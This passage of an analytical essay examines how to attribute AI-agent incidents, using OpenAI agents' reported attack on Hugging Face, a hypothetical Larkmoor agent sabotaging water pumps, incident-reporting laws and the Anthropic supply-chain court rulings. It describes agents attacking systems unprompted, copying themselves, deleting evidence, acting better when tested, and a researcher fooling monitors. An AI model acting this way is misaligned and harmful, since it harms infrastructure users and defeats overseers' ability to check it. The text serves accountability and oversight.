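Unlike the GRU officers whom American prosecutors have charged, OpenAI is within the court's reach and has to respond. If the case goes ahead, California's lawyers can normally demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. They have little need to prove that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, because the company has admitted it. To show that the attack was foreseeable, they would need to find out what OpenAI knew beforehand, including how its staff interpreted the warning signs in May. METR's team could not examine this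 period. The lawyers might also ask for CrowdStrike's findings, the exact prompt and testimony from the dismissed researchers.

The public might still see little of this evidence. OpenAI can ask the judge to dismiss the case, or to seal transcripts that contain trade secrets or could help other hackers. The two sides could also settle before a trial, as Merck and its insurers did over NotPetya. California has its own reasons to present the evidence in the worst light, so its account would need checking too.

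## What if a government announced an AI incident and kept the proof secret?

An invented case shows how the problems of cyber attribution might combine with those of the recent AI incidents. On a Monday, pumps stop at a water company that serves 400,000 people, and engineers need eleven hours to restore the supply. On Thursday, officials announce that an AI agent run by Larkmoor, an imaginary private developer, broke into the control system without anyone telling it to. They say they have high confidence in this but that the evidence is classified. They also warn that the agent may attack again, and they claim emergency powers to run Larkmoor's data centres for 90 days. Larkmoor replies that it has found no sign of an attack and cannot answer evidence it has not seen.

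Suppose the secret evidence is a recording that an intelligence agency made while spying on a foreign hosting company whose customers include hackers. It shows commands travelling from Larkmoor's servers through that company to the pumps. If the agency published the recording, it would lose this source, but the public can't know that.

### Five claims in one announcement

The officials are making five claims, which depend on different evidence:

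1. Somebody attacked the water company. Pumps also stop because of faults and mistakes, as in the supposed cyberattack on a Florida water plant. The company's engineers and logs could probably settle this, and officials could publish most of the logs without exposing a spy.
2. Larkmoor's agent did it. The recording shows that the commands came from Larkmoor's servers, but a hacker might have been using those servers. A better test would be to compare the commands in the water company's logs with those in the agent's transcripts.
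3. Nobody told it to. The recording has little bearing on this. Investigators would need the agent's instructions, the customer's account records and interviews with staff. Hugging Face's own records could not show whether people had started the attack on it.
4. The danger continues. The agent may still be running, or may have copied itself to other machines. Evidence from Monday could be out of date by Thursday.
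5. Taking over the data centres is a suitable response. It might be enough to disconnect one model, and if copies have already spread, controlling Larkmoor's computers might achieve little. Officials could explain most of their reasoning on this openly.

"High confidence" could apply to any of these claims. If officials have a 90 percent chance of being right about each one, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is only about 59 percent. The 2017 assessment at least gave separate confidence levels for several of its judgments, and officials could do the same here without revealing the recording.

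### What carries over from cyberattacks

The officials would also give the first explanation of the attack, which might go uncorrected for some time if it was wrong. OpenAI's mistaken account of its agents' motive stood for five weeks before METR's team corrected it.

Many of the experts journalists would call have something at stake. Some work for Larkmoor's competitors or sell security products, and others have spent years warning of such an attack or dismissing the possibility. They may still be right, as the security companies were about NotPetya, but readers should know about these interests.

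Officials may find it easier to release transcripts selectively than intelligence reports. An AI agent can produce thousands of pages, from which officials could publish ten alarming lines that are genuine but misleading. A later government could publish reassuring lines instead, much as Trump's officials reopened the dispute over Russian interference in the 2016 election.

### Where the comparison breaks down

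In a state cyberattack, the best records are usually on the attacker's computers, where investigators can't reach them without spying. In this case the records are on Larkmoor's servers, and officials can seek a court order for them. This weakens the usual argument for secrecy, because a transcript from those servers exposes no informant or intercept. If it confirmed the recording, officials could publish the transcript and keep the recording secret, though they might have to remove trade secrets and details that would help other attackers. If they had the transcripts and published none of them, the need to protect spies would not explain that decision.

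Like OpenAI, Larkmoor can defend itself in court. But a government has far more power over a company on its own territory than over a foreign army, so a false accusation could harm Larkmoor much more.

Investigators can't make a hacker repeat a crime, but they can sometimes run a model again with the same instructions in a copy of the same environment. If it attacks the imitation pumps, that shows it can and sometimes will carry out such an attack, though not that it did so on Monday. If it doesn't attack, that may be only weak evidence that it didn't on Monday, because models don't behave identically every time. An agent that attacks in one run out of 200 would have about a 61 percent chance of not attacking in any of 100 reruns. It might also recognise the test and behave better.

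The records may be less reliable than they look. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in some of them the agents tried to cover their tracks. METR (2026) also reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered their notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to do the same. Still, if its agent had deleted the evidence, Larkmoor could honestly report that it had found nothing.

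Finally, officials would gain unusually direct power if people believed them. Blaming North Korea for the Sony hack gave the United States grounds for sanctions, but officials who blamed Larkmoor's agent would get control of the company's computers and models, as well as the records that might prove them wrong.

### What reporting laws would reveal

Some governments already require AI developers to report serious incidents, but these laws would do little to help the public in the Larkmoor case. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The report to the state must include the date, a short description, the reason the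 incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law does not require transcripts.

The office can pass reports to the governor, legislators and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public gets only an annual summary, starting in 2027, that combines incidents and leaves out names. If nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, Larkmoor would probably have to report the water company's outage only if the agent had deceived Larkmoor in a way that greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

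New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power to investigate. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice should report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. An eleven-hour outage that engineers repaired might count only as a cybersecurity breach. Officials must protect trade secrets and security information,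 and the Act does not require them to publish incident reports.

These laws could help officials check Larkmoor's account, but they were not designed to help the public check the officials' account.

### How courts treated the Pentagon's claims about Anthropic

Two courts have considered a milder measure against an AI company. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designations excluded it from certain defence work. Anthropic challenged one in California and the other in a federal appeals court in Washington.

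The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. Anthropic had admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

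Secret evidence does not appear to have played a part. The majority's summary of its reasons mentions none. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. The department won in Washington because the judges accepted its doubts about what Claude might do, not because it had secret proof of sabotage.

Lin had reached the opposite conclusion on 27 August, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The memorandum warned that Anthropic might use hidden backdoors or disable Claude during military operations. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access or change Claude once the department has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government backed away from the memorandum's warning and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box"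 model. Lin ruled that the designation was baseless and that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them.

She also compared the accusation with the officials' behaviour. A few days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic about a possible contract, saying "we are very close here". Outsiders could make the same comparison in the Larkmoor case. If the army kept using Larkmoor's agent on its own networks, they would have reason to doubt the warning without seeing any classified evidence, although the army might have a safer version.

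The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The courts also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes passages in which the appeals majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the law did not authorise the exclusion. At a hearing in May she had called it "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

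At the same hearing Neomi Rao, one of the judges in the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box". Government lawyers made a similar argument in California, calling AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Officials could use this argument against Larkmoor too, but it applies to every large model, so it would not show that Larkmoor's was unusually dangerous.

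A court might also hesitate to interfere in an emergency. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war. But taking over Larkmoor's data centres would be much more drastic than the exclusion, which left Anthropic in control of its own computers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

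The appeals ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

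Judges can read secret evidence in civil cases as well as criminal ones. When a Chinese drone maker sued the Defense Department, the government filed a redacted report and gave the trial judge the full version privately, but the judge decided the case on the unclassified record alone (*SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). Getting such evidence published is harder. In an older dispute over trade documents, government lawyers came close to arguing that courts can never overrule a decision to classify something, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *When Can a Court Reject an Agency Classification Claim?*. A judge might therefore find the Larkmoor recording convincing without being able to show the public why.

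### Two ways to be wrong

If the public accepts a false claim, the government takes over an innocent company and may never have to admit its mistake, because it now holds the records. An exaggerated claim could do similar damage. Suppose Larkmoor's agent did attack the pumps, but a customer had told it to. Officials would be right about the attack, but they should be looking for the customer instead of running the data centres. A false alarm would also make people less likely to believe the next true warning.

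If the public dismisses a true claim, the agent may attack again, perhaps at a hospital or a power station. It could copy itself or delete more evidence while people argue. Sceptics can be wrong for sensible reasons, as Kaspersky's researchers were when they dismissed anonymous officials who turned out to be right about the Olympics attack. The sceptics may also never learn they were wrong if the agent attacks again in a way nobody traces to it.

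How much proof people should demand depends on the harm each error would do. Let *A* be the harm from acting on a false claim and *W* the harm from waiting when the claim is true. Acting does less harm on average if the chance that the claim is true is greater than:

*A* ÷ (*A* + *W*)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If waiting would be four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and if acting would be four times as harmful, it rises to 80 percent. Nobody could measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows why different responses need different amounts of proof. Disconnecting an agent for three days does little harm if the claim is false, so fairly weak evidence could justify it. Once the agent is offline, waiting is less dangerous, so officials need stronger evidence before they take over the data centres.

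### Acting first or refusing

Officials who want to act immediately can point out that an attack may take much less time than an investigation. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, while METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. If the government waits to publish proof, the pumps may stop again. Intelligence agencies may also see connections between attacks on several victims that no single company could find. And if the agent used a flaw that other water companies haven't fixed, a detailed public explanation could help somebody copy the attack. That reason for secrecy would no longer apply once the companies had fixed the flaw.

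Supporters of quick action can also argue that officials shouldn't have to prove a disaster will happen before they try to prevent it. Thayer (2026) makes a related argument about Anthropic in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. He accepts, though, that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

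People can refuse the takeover without believing that the officials are lying. The officials could sincerely misread ambiguous evidence, as American analysts did with Iraq's aluminium tubes. Officials also have more to gain from this accusation than from most, so the public should expect them to make it more readily when it is false. Accepting the takeover would make later checks harder, because investigators would need the government's permission to examine the computers. Anthropic's case shows why those checks matter. The backdoor claim sounded serious in a memorandum, but the government backed away from it after the company answered with evidence.

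These arguments mostly concern different measures. The need for speed is a good reason to disconnect the agent and copy its records immediately, but a much weaker reason to run the whole company for 90 days, unless Larkmoor refuses to cooperate or can't find every copy of the agent. The argument for refusing is strongest against the takeover and doesn't justify leaving a possibly dangerous agent online. A reasonable listener could therefore support the disconnection on Thursday and wait for more evidence before accepting the rest.

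### What officials could show without exposing the recording

Outside examiners with security clearances could study the secret evidence and Larkmoor's records together. METR has listed the access that investigators of such incidents need:

- They should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.
- They need complete transcripts or environments, so that they can reconstruct what happened.
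- They should be able to interview staff.
- They should be able to use AI classifiers to search the training data, for example to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

The transcripts and interviews would help test whether Larkmoor's agent attacked the pumps and whether anyone had told it to. Reruns would show whether it might do so again. For a deeper investigation, METR also recommends removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This could explain why the agent acted as it did, but would probably take too long to help with the decision about the data centres. METR suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

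METR designed this list for incidents that companies disclose, so it doesn't cover a government's intercepts. Larkmoor's examiners would also need to see the recording, and officials would need to let them disagree in public. METR used a workable arrangement for its May 2026 report on risks inside AI companies. The companies could decide which of their secrets METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. Under the same terms, officials could cut the hosting company's name but not a finding that a customer had directed the agent.

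Legislators from the opposition could see the recording even sooner. Their agreement would be valuable because they have a political reason to expose a weak case. They should say which of the five claims the evidence supports and whether they asked about milder measures, because a statement that they had "been briefed" would mean little. When Hegseth designated Anthropic, his letters to congressional committees did not describe any less intrusive measures the department had considered, although the law let him act only if none was reasonably available.

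Before any incident, Larkmoor could make its records harder to dispute by calculating a hash of its new transcripts every hour and sending it to an outside body. The hash would expose any later change to the transcripts without revealing their contents. This would not help if the agent had falsified a transcript before Larkmoor calculated the hash, so the company would also need monitors that the agent couldn't reach. The intelligence agency could similarly publish a hash of its secret file on the day of the announcement. Examiners could then confirm that nobody had rewritten the file to fit what officials found in the data centres.

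Rival AI laboratories have the staff and equipment to rerun the model, but they might profit from Larkmoor's disgrace or learn its trade secrets. They could send their tests to a sealed computer the examiners control and receive the results without getting a copy of the model. Rivals might also want to clear Larkmoor, because the government could take over their computers next. It would therefore be sensible to use more than one laboratory and have each say in advance what result would change its mind.

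Emergency powers could also expire unless officials produce evidence. The law that the appeals court applied to Anthropic lets an agency act before giving notice if national security makes the action urgent, but then requires notice only "as soon as practicable". Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the written determination of 3 March on 19 March, although a letter announcing the designation had arrived on 4 March. A fixed deadline would be clearer. For example, the order to disconnect Larkmoor's agent could lapse after seven days unless a judge had examined the recording, and control of the data centres could end after 30 days unless the examiners had published a report.

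Officials might try to meet such a deadline with vague material, as they did with the GRIZZLY STEPPE report, so a judge or the examiners should decide whether the evidence is good enough. If the deadline arrived while the agent was still dangerous and the recording still too valuable to publish, legislators could vote for a short extension after hearing privately from the examiners and Larkmoor.
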